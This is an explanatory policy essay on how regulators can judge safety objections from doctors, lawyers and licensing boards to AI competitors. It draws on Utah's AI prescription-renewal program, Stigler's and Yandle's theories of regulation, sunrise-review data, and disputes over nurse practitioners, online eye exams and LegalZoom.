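# Judging safety objections to AI competitors from doctors, lawyers, banks and licensing boards

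## What a safety objection is and why motive does not settle it

In January 2026 Utah let an artificial intelligence (AI) system from the company Doctronic begin renewing residents' prescriptions, at first with a physician reviewing every renewal. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately, arguing that a renewal calls for a clinician's judgment. Patients could be harmed if the board is right, but doctors could also lose work if the system succeeds.

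In a safety objection, a profession, firm or trade body that already supplies a service (the incumbent) argues that a new supplier (the challenger, here a company selling an AI product) endangers the public and that the state should bar or restrict it. Doctors, lawyers and banks have all raised safety objections to AI products, and regulators, legislators and reporters then have to judge them. An incumbent may also use a safety objection to win protection from competition, in which case the objection is a pretext. Critics readily make that charge but can seldom prove it, because it concerns private intentions.

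### Licenses and the work they reserve

Many of these disputes depend on licensing law. An occupational license is the legal permission a person needs to do a given kind of work. A licensing board is the state body that grants these licenses, disciplines license holders and pursues people who work without one. Boards' powers vary by state. In Utah, the medical board only advises the Department of Commerce and its Division of Professional Licensing (DOPL), according to the department's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). A profession's scope of practice is the set of tasks the law lets its members perform. A physician assistant, for example, may do some of what a physician does but not all of it. Doing licensed work without the required license is unauthorized practice. The standard example is a nonlawyer giving legal advice.

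In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press that state and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. Doctronic, whose software renews prescriptions, could start only because Utah has a regulatory sandbox, a program in which the state suspends some rules for a company for a limited time and under supervision. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that Utah had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license."

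The board's letter contains two different claims. The first, about scope of practice, is that overseeing refills is "reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners." This claim concerns who may do the work today and leaves open what would happen if someone or something else did it. The second is about safety. The board wrote that each refill requires a clinician to reconsider the dose and look for side effects, new drug interactions and contraindications (reasons why a drug is unsafe for a particular patient), and that people who refill without such a check may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. People can test the safety claim by counting how often the software misses an interaction and how often a busy clinic does.

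The usual reason for licensing doctors is that patients can rarely tell a good one from a bad one in advance, and sometimes can't afterwards either. Licensing requires doctors to train before they practice, and the threat of losing the license gives them a reason to be careful. Public Citizen, a consumer group that backed the Utah board, argued that software holds no license and assumes no professional duties, and that a patient it harms may struggle to find out who is responsible.

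The same requirement also keeps competitors out. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, called the license "an effective barrier to entry" because working without one is a crime, even for a rival who does good work at a lower price. Since one provision has both effects, showing that a license raises its holders' incomes doesn't show that it fails to protect the public, nor does showing that it protects the public rule out that it raises incomes. The people who run the system also have both expertise and a stake in the outcome. The eleven members who signed the Utah letter are eight physicians and three physician assistants, whose training is a reason to listen to them about refills and also gives them a stake in who does refills.

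### Stigler on why industries seek regulation

Stigler argued that as a rule regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. Many economists before him had assumed that governments regulate to protect the public and sometimes do it badly. He listed four things an industry may want the state to do with its power to coerce, which private firms lack: pay a subsidy, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products (or promote complementary ones), and fix prices.

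Keeping rivals out is often worth more to an industry than cash. Stigler's example was the quota on imported oil, which he estimated cost Americans $5 billion a year or more in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry as much. Refiners preferred the quota because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer it attracted. Stigler hypothesized that every industry or occupation with enough political power will try to control entry.

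According to this theory, industries get their way because the gains are concentrated and the costs are spread thin. A refiner gains enough from the quota to spend money and effort keeping it, while a driver loses only a little on each tank of fuel and has no reason to study oil policy. A legislator who turns down ten industries will face an opponent backed by all ten at the next election, and the drivers will probably not notice. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies the same reasoning to technology law and expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules, so the theory covers them as well as doctors and lawyers.

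Stigler tested the idea on trucks, which in the early 1930s were taking freight from the railroads. Every state by then limited truck weights. He fitted an equation to the limits in the 48 states:

weight limit = a + b × (trucks per 1,000 farm workers) + c × (average length of a railroad haul) + d × (share of highways with a good surface)

Trucks competed with railroads mainly on short hauls, so if railroads were influencing the weight limits, states with short rail hauls should have had the strictest ones, and they did. For four-wheel trucks, an extra 100 miles of average rail haul went with a limit about 2,900 pounds higher, and the three factors together accounted for about half of the variation among states. Texas and Louisiana provided more direct evidence. They set a 7,000-pound payload limit for trucks serving two or more railroad stations, which competed with the railroad, and a 14,000-pound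 limit for trucks serving only one, which did not.

Road safety is a poor explanation for the Texas and Louisiana rule, but it could much more easily explain the 48-state pattern. Drawing on the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the states with long rail hauls may have been the thinly populated ones. Heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have chosen the same limits.

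Stigler's second test has the same problem. He expected states to license an occupation earlier where it was larger and more concentrated in cities, since such groups organize more easily. He admitted that the results were "not robust," and more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. Even if they had been significant, Carrigan and Coglianese note, states may have licensed first where the public most needed it, in cities and in trades with many customers. They add that Stigler assumed private and public interests conflicted without showing that they did, and that he gave little thought to rules that serve both.

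His paper is still the usual starting point for discussions of regulatory capture, though it doesn't use the phrase. Regulatory capture is the steering of a regulator or rule toward the regulated industry's interests and away from the public's. The paper gives good reason to expect incumbents to ask for barriers, but it is much less help in deciding whether a particular barrier is justified.

### Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists

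Stigler left open how a narrow interest gets a rule past a public that would reject it if asked directly. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle offered an answer drawn from his own career. He was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for competition and consumer protection. In 1976 he had joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics and to find industry on his side against costly rules. But many of the regulators already knew the economics, and some industry representatives were afraid he would get the rules removed.

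Yandle concluded that companies and unions look to regulators to protect them from competition, new technology and losses that could threaten their profits or jobs, and that a well-designed regulation can do this while appearing to serve the public. His example was the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for it on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, also favor it because it closes their legal competitors that day. Regulators are content too because the law is easy to administer.

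Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle explained how the two groups divide the work. The Baptists supply the public argument and monitor enforcement so the bootleggers don't have to. The bootleggers put some of their expected profits into politics. He thought neither moral appeal nor money would usually be enough alone.

Yandle also drew attention to the wording of rules. Bootleggers back a ban on Sunday sales because it sends them customers. They would not back a ban on Sunday drinking, though it addresses the same moral concern and some Baptists might support it. In the same essay he cites a real case, the 1977 Clean Air Act, which he says required every new coal-fired power plant to install costly scrubbers (equipment that cleans the exhaust) whether or not the plant burned dirty coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the requirement. So did interests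 tied to high-sulfur eastern coal, because a power company that had to buy scrubbers anyway had less reason to pay for cleaner western coal.

### A coalition without a plot

In the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, two groups each support a rule for their own reasons, and the effect is the same even if they have never spoken. People sometimes use the phrase to accuse the groups of coordinating their story, but the theory doesn't require that. In Utah, Public Citizen could endorse the medical board's letter because it found the argument persuasive.

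No one has to be lying, either. The R Street Institute, a think tank that prefers private governance of AI to new regulation, grants that such alliances "need not be cynical," since people in an industry may share the advocates' worries. This seems especially likely in a profession. A doctor who has seen a patient injured by an unreviewed refill will believe that refills need review, and will tend to remember that patient better than the hundreds who refilled without incident or went without the drug because they couldn't get an appointment. The belief may be accurate, exaggerated or wrong, and the doctor may be unable to tell which from personal experience.

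Yandle has been just as cautious about AI companies. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, asked a Senate committee for an agency that would license powerful AI systems. In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle wrote that the appeal might be altruistic and asked "who can know?" He added that a sheltered market would favor a company that had entered early and helped set the standards.

In the Utah dispute, the board wrote that "AI or other financial motivations" had overridden the duty to protect patients. The Department of Commerce replied that neither it nor the state had any interest in a company's financial results. Knowing whether either statement was true would not tell a legislator whether the software catches drug interactions.

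### Sorting objections by harm and rule

So it's better to ask two other questions, both of which outsiders can investigate. Does evidence support the harm that the objector describes? If so, does the rule that the objector wants fit that harm? The answers sort safety objections into three classes:

- **(a) A supported harm and a fitting rule.** There is good evidence that the product causes the harm, and the rule prevents it without shutting out more competitors than it has to.
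- **(b) A supported harm and a rule wider than the harm.** The danger is real, but the rule also blocks products or uses that don't pose it, and a less restrictive alternative would protect the public as well.
- **(c) An unsupported harm.** The objector offers no good evidence of the harm, or the evidence points the other way.

Each class of objection calls for a different response. A regulator should adopt a rule that fits a supported harm even if incumbents profit from it. On Yandle's account, the scrubber requirement was an overbroad rule. Pollution was a real harm, but the rule covered plants that burned clean coal, and a limit on emissions would have let power companies choose the cheapest way to comply. When the evidence doesn't support a claimed harm, the regulator should decline the rule and say what evidence would change that decision. For a new product, evidence may be missing only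 because nobody has looked for it yet, which is a reason to look and possibly to run a supervised trial. An objection can move from one class to another as results come in.

The American College of Physicians (2026) is an interested party, but its argument can be checked without trusting the college. It represents 163,000 internists and medical students, including 1,827 internists in Utah, and internists handle renewals. The college wrote to the board that agreement between the software and reviewing physicians does not by itself establish safety. That is correct regardless of the college's motive, because a tool could agree with physicians in 99 cases out of 100 and still be dangerous if it missed a lethal interaction in the hundredth. The college also named the evidence it wanted, including independent, peer-reviewed studies and reporting of adverse events, and it opposed renewals without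 physician review until that evidence exists.

The board asked for more than the college did. It wanted the whole program suspended, including the phase in which a physician approves every renewal. If the danger lies in software acting alone, that goes further than the danger requires, which was essentially the department's reason for refusing. Public Citizen countered that physicians under pressure to work fast may approve whatever the software recommends, making the supervision nominal. If so, the danger extends to the supervised phase, and suspension looks much more reasonable. The disagreement now comes down to how often reviewing physicians catch the software's mistakes, a measurable question that arguing about whether the board is greedy would not have identified.

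Knowing whether an objector is sincere also wouldn't settle the policy, even if someone could find out, because a rule has the same effects on patients and competitors whatever its supporters felt. Sincere people press for useless rules, and a trade body that cares only about its members' fees can be right that a product is dangerous. It may be the first to know, since its members see the failures.

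Interests still matter. Someone with money at stake may choose which cases to report, so figures collected only by an interested party, whether incumbent or challenger, deserve less weight until others confirm them. Knowing who profits also helps in reading a proposed rule. Yandle's list of clues includes stricter standards for new suppliers than for old ones, exemptions for existing businesses, and requirements to use a particular technology where the rule could have set a performance standard.

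## Estimate how often the safety case is weak

A regulator who knew how often safety objections to AI lacked good evidence could use that rate to decide how skeptical to be of the next one. Research on licensing doesn't provide the rate, because the nearest studies count disputes between people. The closest they come to AI is a few lawsuits over online legal forms. Anyone who hears a rate quoted for AI should ask which objections were counted and who judged them.

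### What a proper count would need

The count could cover every written objection to AI products that incumbents filed with, say, state medical boards and bar regulators over five years, including those that nobody outside the agency noticed. This would be better than counting objections in newspaper stories, since reporters pick the striking disputes. The count would also need a rule for whether a trade association that sends the same letter to ten states has made one objection or ten.

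Before reading the objections, the researchers should also set a standard for evidence of harm. The policy scholar Charles Wheelan (2011) proposes a demanding one in *Occupational Licensure*. People who want a licensing requirement should have to show that the work can hurt the public and that the training or exam they propose would reduce the danger. If it is uncertain whether the training or exam would help, Wheelan would have the state refuse. By that standard, an objection with no evidence either way is weak. A more cautious reviewer would call it unresolved, and a large share of objections to a new product may fall into that group. Class (c) in the earlier sorting covers both harms with no evidence yet and harms that the evidence contradicts, so a count should report the two separately.

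Last, the people who sort the objections should have no stake in the result. Ideally, two of them would work independently, with the objector's name hidden, and publish how often they agreed.

### How state reviewers judged requests for licenses

Government reviewers have done something similar for proposals to license occupations. As of 2022, 22 states had sunrise laws, under which a state agency or legislative committee examines a proposed license before lawmakers decide on it. The reviewer typically asks whether unlicensed practice harms the public, whether the benefits of regulation exceed its costs, and whether a milder rule would be enough. Sanchez, Pohl and Knepper (2022) gathered 397 sunrise reports from 15 states for *Too Many Licenses?*. The reports date from 1985 to 2017 and contain 494 reviews of 208 occupations, including acupuncturists and taxidermists.

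Trade and professional associations, whose members stood to gain, requested 83% of the 405 reviews that named a requester. Consumers requested 14, about 4%, and industry groups joined them in five of those. The reviews therefore mostly show what happened when an official checked a safety argument made by members of the occupation.

| What the reviewers recommended | Share of the 494 reviews | Nearest class of objection |
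|---|---|---|
| No new regulation | 54% | (c) unsupported harm |
| A milder rule, or keeping or amending an existing license | 20% | (b) rule wider than the harm |
| A new or separate license | 20% | (a) supported harm, fitting rule |
| No firm recommendation | 7% | unresolved |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

About 80% of the reviews in the study declined to recommend a license, but that figure overstates how often the safety case was weak. It includes the 7% in which reviewers made no recommendation, usually because they thought they had too little information, and the 20% in which they wanted some other measure. The 54% in which they turned down regulation is closer to a measure of weak cases, but it is probably too high as well, because reviewers sometimes turned down regulation of work they agreed was dangerous.

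Dialysis technicians, for example, run the machines that clean the blood of patients with kidney failure, and a mistake can kill. Reviewers in four of the five states that reviewed them concluded that licensing was unwarranted. In Colorado, the reviewers found that most complaints concerned infection control and quality of care. They did not trace these problems to the technicians' skills or training, and they saw no evidence that a license would lower the risk. Surgical assistants make incisions and remove veins, but Georgia's reviewers knew of no complaints against them, and Colorado's found no evidence of harm. Both noted that assistants work directly under a surgeon in hospitals with strict rules. A recommendation of "no new regulation" can therefore mean that existing safeguards are working.

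Reviewers were somewhat more receptive to new regulation of health occupations, which made up 265 of the reviews. They recommended no new regulation in 49% of the health reviews, compared with 59% of the others. They still declined to recommend a new or separate license in 75% of the health reviews.

The answer also depended heavily on who was reviewing. Colorado's reviewers recommended a new license in 8% of cases and Arizona's in 61%. Colorado gives a small research office at least ten months to interview people on all sides and search for complaints. In Arizona, legislative committees decide in one or a few meetings, mostly on evidence from the interested parties, which is often anecdotes and warnings. Overall, reviewers recommended a new license in 18% of cases. The rate would be 14% without Arizona and about 22% without Colorado, which supplied almost a third of the reviews.

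State laws also set different standards of harm. Florida, Utah and West Virginia require a significant or substantial threat, while potential harm is enough in Hawaii and Maine. Only six of the 15 states ask for evidence of past harm. The legal threshold doesn't seem to have had much effect on recommendations, though. Hawaii has one of the lowest, but its auditor recommended new licenses in only 9% of reviews.

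The agreement between reviewers in different states offers some reassurance. For 20 occupations that more than one state examined, every reviewer recommended no new regulation. Reviewers unanimously favored a license for only two, assisted living administrators and domestic violence counselors. Their judgments were not fully independent, since reviewers may look at what other states have done, as Vermont's do.

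A count by occupation would give a different answer from a count by review, because nearly a third of the reviews concerned an occupation that had applied in the same state more than once. Colorado's private investigators applied five times. For these occupations, reviewers recommended a license in 3% of the earlier reviews and 22% of the final ones. The applicants may have come back with better evidence, or they may have worn the reviewers down. Sanchez and colleagues can't tell which.

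The Institute for Justice, which published the study, represents people who challenge licensing laws in court, so it has a position to defend. This is more of a concern for the study's commentary than for its percentages, because the recommendations are in public documents and other researchers can recode them to check the figures. The study is, by its own account, mainly descriptive and wasn't designed to determine which licenses are necessary.

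The laws that legislatures later passed are weak evidence of how strong the safety case was. By 2018, legislatures had enacted a new or separate license after 41% of the reviews, about twice as often as reviewers had recommended one.

### What officials knew about harm from nonlawyers

A second substitute comes from the officials who pursue people accused of practicing law without a license. In the summer of 2013, Rhode and Ricca surveyed the bar committees, prosecutors and other bodies that enforce the bans on unauthorized practice (*Protecting the Profession or the Public?*, 2014). They heard from 47 bodies in 42 states and the District of Columbia. Among respondents, 84% called unauthorized practice a threat to the public and 78% called it a threat to lawyers, but 69% could not recall a serious injury in the past year. Nearly all of those who could recall one described immigration fraud,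 typically against an undocumented immigrant who had paid a large sum and got nothing.

These are percentages of officials, so they don't mean that 69% of complaints were groundless. More than a fifth of the jurisdictions that gave a figure received ten or fewer complaints a year, and an office with so few could easily go a year without a serious case. One office reported 520, and an official there would count the same in the survey whether they remembered one injury or fifty.

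Of the 31 jurisdictions that could answer, 74% reported that clients or consumers made no more than half of the complaints, and 42% reported that lawyers made at least half. A lawyer may report a nonlawyer after meeting an injured client. But some officials told Rhode and Ricca that lawyers reported nonlawyers after seeing their advertisements, because the lawyers thought they were losing work to them.

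The Virginia state bar's ethics counsel acknowledged that the bar had not shown any harm from nonlawyers who prepare routine documents. The bar still maintained that companies like LegalZoom, which helps customers choose and complete legal forms online, were practicing law without authority. North Carolina's deputy counsel thought that asking about legitimate unlicensed providers missed the point, since the legislature had made their work a crime. That argument is about scope of practice and does not depend on whether any client was harmed.

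Rhode and Ricca also read 103 court decisions from the previous ten years in which unauthorized practice by nonlawyers was an important issue. The court mentioned protecting the public in 56% of them. It analyzed whether the conduct had caused or could cause harm in only 25%, and considered whether the service met a public need in 11%. Courts often had no legal reason to examine harm. The Ohio Supreme Court, for example, has held that proof of actual harm is unnecessary because the ban is meant to prevent harm. The decisions show that the safety argument is rarely tested in court, but not how often it would fail if it were.

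An earlier survey by Rhode comes closer to giving a rate for 1979. Bar committee chairs reported 1,188 investigations, inquiries and complaints, and only 2% came from a customer and involved a specific injury. Some of the other 98% may still have had merit, since a lawyer could report harm to a client who never complained. By 2013 customers had become a more common source, and Rhode and Ricca concluded that public harm was playing a growing part in enforcement.

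Rhode was not neutral. As a law student in the 1970s she worked in a legal aid office that prepared a do-it-yourself divorce kit, and the local bar threatened to bring charges over it. The article argues for licensing qualified nonlawyers. But the finding about remembered injuries came from the enforcers, who had reason to stress the danger of what they policed, so it deserves more weight than a critic's own estimate. Studies that directly compare the work of nonlawyers and lawyers would test for harm better than officials' memories do.

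### Whether dangerous work is more likely to need a license

Researchers can also use licensing laws to infer what legislators respond to. If legislators mainly responded to danger, they would license the most dangerous occupations, and political strength would matter little. Wheelan tested this in *Politics or Public Interest?* on 131 Illinois occupations, 35 of which the state licensed in 1997. He measured danger by liability insurance premiums, assuming that insurers charge more where they expect more claims. He measured political organization by the size and budget of the occupation's state association. He also recorded each occupation's clients, because a hospital that employs members of an occupation can fight a licensing bill more easily than scattered customers can.

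A second study in the same paper examined why 35 states and the District of Columbia licensed respiratory therapists while other states didn't. Wheelan concluded that both studies support the political theory of licensing, in which occupations seek licensing to restrict entry.

Premiums are an imperfect measure, however. They reflect injuries that lead to claims, so work whose victims rarely sue will look safe. Licensing might also lower premiums by keeping out careless workers, so an occupation could look safe because it is licensed. The main test also covers only one state at one time.

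A much larger study suggests that danger plays a bigger role in regulation. Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025), in *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, traced regulation of more than 250 occupations from 1870 to 2020. They used task descriptions to score how serious the consequences of a worker's error would be. An occupation one standard deviation above average on that score was about seven percentage points more likely to be under state regulation in 2020. That score, together with scores for the complexity of the work and the amount of personal contact, explained nearly half of the variation among occupations in how many workers hold a license.

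Political organization mattered too. Across nine large occupations, the chance that a state regulated the work rose by an average of more than 20 percentage points within five years of the founding of a state professional association. *Licensing Health Care Professionals, State Action and Antitrust Policy* (Blair and Durrance, 2015) reviews earlier studies with similar results. In one, covering 30 professions, states adopted licensing faster for occupations with more prestige and older national associations. Carollo and colleagues conclude that public and private interests worked together, which fits Yandle's theory better than greed alone.

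One of their tests examined whether the arrival of new competitors led to regulation. During the era of mass European migration, immigrants tended to settle where earlier immigrants from their country lived, and nationalities differed in the trades they worked in. The researchers used these patterns to predict which trades in which states would face an influx, without relying on local conditions that might also have produced new laws. Trades more exposed to immigrant competition were more likely to become regulated. The prediction matched the actual growth in immigrant workers closely before regulation and much less closely afterwards, which suggests that the rules shielded the workers already there. There may also have been real concerns about the quality of the newcomers' work, so the result doesn't show that the stated reasons for the rules were false. It does give some reason to expect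 more safety objections when AI enters a market, whether or not the product is dangerous.

### Why a shortage of recorded injuries proves little

A low number of injuries could mean that the restriction works. Three-quarters of the officials in Rhode and Ricca's survey believed they had stopped the unauthorized practice in at least three-quarters of their cases. If they were right, they prevented some injuries, and the low number would be evidence for enforcement.

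It could also mean that victims keep quiet. Undocumented immigrants who pay a fake lawyer are often unwilling to go to the authorities. If a will is defective, the person who bought it never finds out, and the heirs may discover the defect decades later. The general counsel of New Mexico's state bar said that the office heard about unauthorized practice only "when it goes really bad." A Missouri official admitted to not knowing how often it went wrong or how often it went right. Nobody can calculate a rate of harm without knowing how often it goes right, even if every injury is on record.

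States may not be collecting either number. In Illinois the CLIMB Task Force, a group of legislators, regulators, academics and license holders, found that the state did not systematically gather or analyze the data needed to tell whether its licensing requirements protect the public. The task force found very little disciplinary action in low- and moderate-income occupations. When the state did act, it was most often because a statute required discipline for unpaid taxes or child support. Such records can't support an incumbent's claim that its license prevents harm or a challenger's claim that unlicensed work is safe.

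The sunrise figures have a selection problem that matters especially for medicine and law. Attorneys, pharmacists and physicians were among the first occupations states regulated, long before sunrise reviews existed. The reviews from 1985 onward covered occupations that were still unlicensed or wanted a separate license. Carollo and colleagues found that states generally regulated riskier work earlier, so the safety case for a doctor's license is probably stronger than the average case in the sample. Sanchez and colleagues also left out reviews of changes to scope of practice, which are closer to a dispute over whether software may renew a prescription.

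Another difference could instead make weak cases more common among objections to AI products than among requests for state review. In several of the states, an occupation had to file a detailed application to get a review, and four of them charged a fee of $500 to $1,000, which may have discouraged the flimsiest requests. An objection to an AI product may take no more than a letter. Nobody has measured which of the two effects is larger.

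Disputes between people may not be a good guide to the risks of software. A bad paralegal harms one client at a time, but a fault in a program can affect everyone who uses that version before anyone notices a pattern. A record of few injuries from human competitors is therefore poor evidence that an AI product is safe. However, the worst harm in Rhode and Ricca's survey was fraud by people who took money and did nothing, which is little guide to a product that does the work but sometimes does it badly. Software can also record each decision, and a regulator can run it on the same test cases as a human, which is hard to arrange with a thousand scattered practitioners.

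### Why there is no range for AI

These problems prevent a reliable estimate, even as a range, of the share of AI safety objections that are weak. The sunrise rates are the best available starting point, but they vary greatly with the choice of reviewer, and a small calculation shows how much that choice matters.

Suppose a regulator uses a sunrise rate as the initial probability that a requested restriction is justified. New evidence then changes the odds by a simple rule:

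odds after the evidence = odds before × how many times likelier the evidence is if the restriction is justified

Suppose an independent test finds dangerous errors, a result four times as likely when the restriction is justified as when it isn't. If we start from the overall rate of 18%, the odds that the restriction is justified rise from 18:82 to about 72:82, a probability of 47%. The same test gives 26% if we start from Colorado's 8%, and 86% if we start from Arizona's 61%. These estimates differ only because they start from different groups of past reviewers.

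The sunrise record justifies asking for evidence before granting a restriction. Reviewers who examined incumbents' requests recommended a license about a fifth of the time, and a quarter of the time in health. A medical board or bar association that wants to exclude an AI product shouldn't win on its authority alone, but its objection shouldn't be dismissed because other occupations made poor cases, particularly when nobody has yet tested the product.

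## Compare with earlier disputes whose outcome is known

Nobody can say how often safety objections to AI are weak, but a regulator can check how the warnings turned out in older disputes over cheaper or more convenient services. It should start with the supporters' original wording of the warning, because in hindsight a vague warning seems precise if it came true and motivated by greed if it didn't. It then needs to know who pressed the warning, what rule followed, and what later evidence showed about the harm described.

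Later evidence clearly confirmed the incumbents' safety warning in only one of four such disputes, the one about stimulant prescriptions. In the other three, the evidence is too mixed or thin to clearly confirm or refute the warning.

### Nurse practitioners without physician supervision

Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who diagnose patients and prescribe drugs. Physicians' associations have long argued that patients are at risk unless a physician supervises these nurses. The dispute continues in Michigan, where the state's family physicians' academy calls a bill to widen nurse practitioners' role "dangerous legislation," according to the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank. Many other states have dropped the supervision requirement. Nurse practitioners could work independently in 23 states in 2008 (Svorny, 2008, *Medical Licensing*) and in 34 by 2023 (Chicago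 Policy Review, *America's manufactured medical shortage*).

For years the research seemed to contradict the physicians, but most of the studies were too weak to find a moderate difference. The American Medical Association's (AMA's) own education council reviewed more than 50 studies and reported that the peer-reviewed ones "almost uniformly" found care by nonphysicians acceptable. Svorny, who wants states to abolish medical licensing, said that physicians' groups could not point to a single study showing worse outcomes. However, some trials compared fewer than ten physicians with fewer than ten nurse practitioners, and a 2005 review found only one study large enough to test whether care was equivalent.

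A much stronger later study, Chan and Chen's *The Productivity of Professions* (2022), favors physicians. It examines 1.1 million visits to emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, which in December 2016 let nurse practitioners work without physician supervision. The departments give nurse practitioners healthier patients, so simply comparing their patients with physicians' patients would mislead. Chan and Chen instead relied on differences in the number of nurse practitioners on duty, because a patient who arrives when more of them are working is more likely to see one, however sick the patient is. They compared patients who came to the same department at the same time of day, on the same day of the week and in the same month, but when different numbers of nurse practitioners were on duty.

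On average, seeing a nurse practitioner lengthened the visit by 11%, raised its cost by 7% and raised preventable hospitalizations over the next 30 days by 20%. In the simple comparison, cost and hospitalizations had both been lower for nurse practitioners' patients. An AI product that takes only easy cases could look safer than it is for the same reason. Chan and Chen found no statistically significant difference in deaths, but their estimate isn't precise enough to be very reassuring. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 percentage points fewer deaths to 0.11 more, and the upper end would mean about one extra death per 900 patients.

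The AMA's *Nurse practitioners' care linked to 11% longer stays in the ED* presents these figures as findings about care "without physician supervision." But Chan and Chen compared nurse practitioners with physicians, not supervised nurse practitioners with unsupervised ones, so the figures don't show how much of the gap a supervision requirement would close.

Emergency medicine is also an unusually hard test for nurse practitioners. About 4% of them work in emergency care, compared with about a third in primary care. The gaps in cost and length of stay were also smaller for patients with fewer other illnesses. A 2025 study of primary care by Currie and Zhang found that nurse practitioners and physician assistants treating veterans may do no worse than physicians. But Chan and Chen note that its data come mostly from years when physicians still supervised both groups. Neither study directly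 tests unsupervised primary care.

Individual providers also vary widely. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner is more productive than a randomly chosen physician up to 38% of the time. Within each profession, a provider at the 25th percentile of productivity costs about $900,000 a year more in medical spending than one at the 75th, roughly three times the average gap between the professions. Job title is therefore only a rough guide to who gives good care. There is real evidence for the physicians' warning about complicated emergency cases, but their associations haven't shown that routine care needs the same restriction.

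### Online eye tests

Opternative, a Chicago company now called Visibly, began offering an online eye test in South Carolina in 2014. Customers who already had a lens prescription stood ten feet from a computer screen and answered questions about what they saw. For $35 they could send the results to an eye doctor licensed in the state, who decided whether to write a new prescription. In 2016 the legislature barred prescriptions based solely on such automated tests. At least two other states had passed similar laws, according to Fox Business' *Online eye exam company sues South Carolina over ban*.

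The South Carolina Optometric Physicians Association lobbied for the ban. Its safety case appears in Justice Few's opinion for the state supreme court, *Opternative, Inc. v. South Carolina Board of Medical Examiners* (2026), which relies on affidavits from an optometrist and a neuro-ophthalmologist. They said an in-person examination can reveal glaucoma, diabetes and other diseases that a customer who takes only the online test may not find out about. A badly fitted contact lens can scar the eye without causing symptoms. Customers might also mistake the online test for a full examination.

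*Final Brief of Appellant*, by the company's lawyers, Windham, McNamara and Coleman, gives a different account. It is partisan but cites the court record, including the association's internal messages. The American Optometric Association had drafted a model bill for state groups to adapt. The South Carolina group's head of lobbying called online care "a huge threat to our profession" and urged colleagues to "attack aggressively." The group avoided naming Opternative in public because legislators "frown upon" bills aimed at one business. Governor Nikki Haley vetoed the bill because she saw it as a way to stifle competition, and legislators overrode the veto by 98 to 1 and 39 to 3. The group wrote "Good-bye Opternative!" in an email afterwards.

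The messages almost certainly show a commercial motive, but the testimony is more useful for judging the safety claim. Witnesses on both sides accepted that healthy people need a full eye examination once by age 40 and then every few years. Two of the association's witnesses had renewed lens prescriptions without doing one. According to the brief, a state official conceded that the law doesn't require a full examination either, only "some type of human involvement" in collecting the information, which an unlicensed assistant could provide. Kurt Heitman, a Greenville ophthalmologist (a physician who treats eye disease), said that the state's ophthalmologists' group did not share the optometrists' concern (Holdman, 2026, *SC Supreme Court upholds ban of online eye exams for glasses*).

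The court upheld the ban in January 2026. Under the lenient standard it applied, the company had to disprove every conceivable justification for the law, and Justice Few acknowledged that the two experts' affidavits also contained support for the opposite conclusion. A regulator can therefore learn very little from the ruling about whether the test is dangerous.

The company's regulatory record gives the optometrists some support. In *Opternative Inc MARCS-CMS 532477* (2017), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned the company that it was selling the test without clearance. The American Optometric Association had complained to the agency and said the warning confirmed its complaint. Lovett reported for MobiHealthNews that the company recalled its online refraction test in 2019 for lack of FDA authorization. The company later paid $500,000 to settle with eleven states. Their investigation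 had raised concerns that the company had not substantiated its claims, including the claim that the test was as accurate as an in-person examination, according to the Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Ford Announces Settlement with Telehealth Company Visibly* (2023).

The FDA cleared a Visibly product in August 2022. The agency's database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2022), lists a digital visual acuity test, which measures how clearly a person sees. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *FDA Approves Online Vision Exam Technology* describes a test for adults aged 22 to 40 who are renewing a prescription, with an eye care provider reviewing the results. The clearance covers a narrower group than the service in the South Carolina case, which accepted customers from 18 to 55, and it came eight years after the company entered the state.

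It doesn't address the optometrists' main worry either, because an acuity test doesn't look for disease. The test is available in 35 states, so researchers could check whether eye disease goes undiagnosed for longer there than in South Carolina. The court's opinion cites no such comparison and no patient harmed by the test. The complaint that the company had sold an uncleared test was correct, but the warning about disease remains unconfirmed.

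### LegalZoom

LegalZoom's software produces legal documents from customers' answers to questions, and bar officials mostly objected that this was the unauthorized practice of law. They also worried that customers would treat a form as a substitute for a lawyer's advice.

One of the most serious cases was a class action that three customers filed against LegalZoom in Missouri in 2010. People there who have paid an unlicensed provider for legal work can recover three times the fee, as Hadfield (2011) explains in *Gillian Hadfield on Evidence-based Regulation for Law*. Hadfield had recently joined a LegalZoom advisory board. The amount depends on what the customer paid, so it doesn't measure losses from a defective document. In August 2011 the federal court ruled that LegalZoom could be practicing law without a license, according to Balasubramani (2011) in *Missouri Federal Court Says LegalZoom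 Could be Engaged in the Unauthorized Practice*.

The parties settled shortly before trial. LegalZoom kept operating in Missouri and agreed to compensate customers, as the ABA Journal reported in *LegalZoom Can Continue to Offer Documents in Missouri Under Proposed Settlement*. It also paid attorneys' fees and changed parts of its website. A year earlier, a settlement with Washington's attorney general had barred it from giving individualized advice about its forms.

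The longest dispute was in North Carolina. According to the ABA Journal and Bloomberg BNA's *LegalZoom Fought the North Carolina Bar and LegalZoom Won*, the state bar cleared LegalZoom in 2003, told it to stop in 2008 and refused to register its prepaid legal plan in 2010, and LegalZoom then sued. In June 2015 LegalZoom also filed a $10.5 million antitrust suit, relying on that year's US Supreme Court ruling against the state's dental board over teeth whitening.

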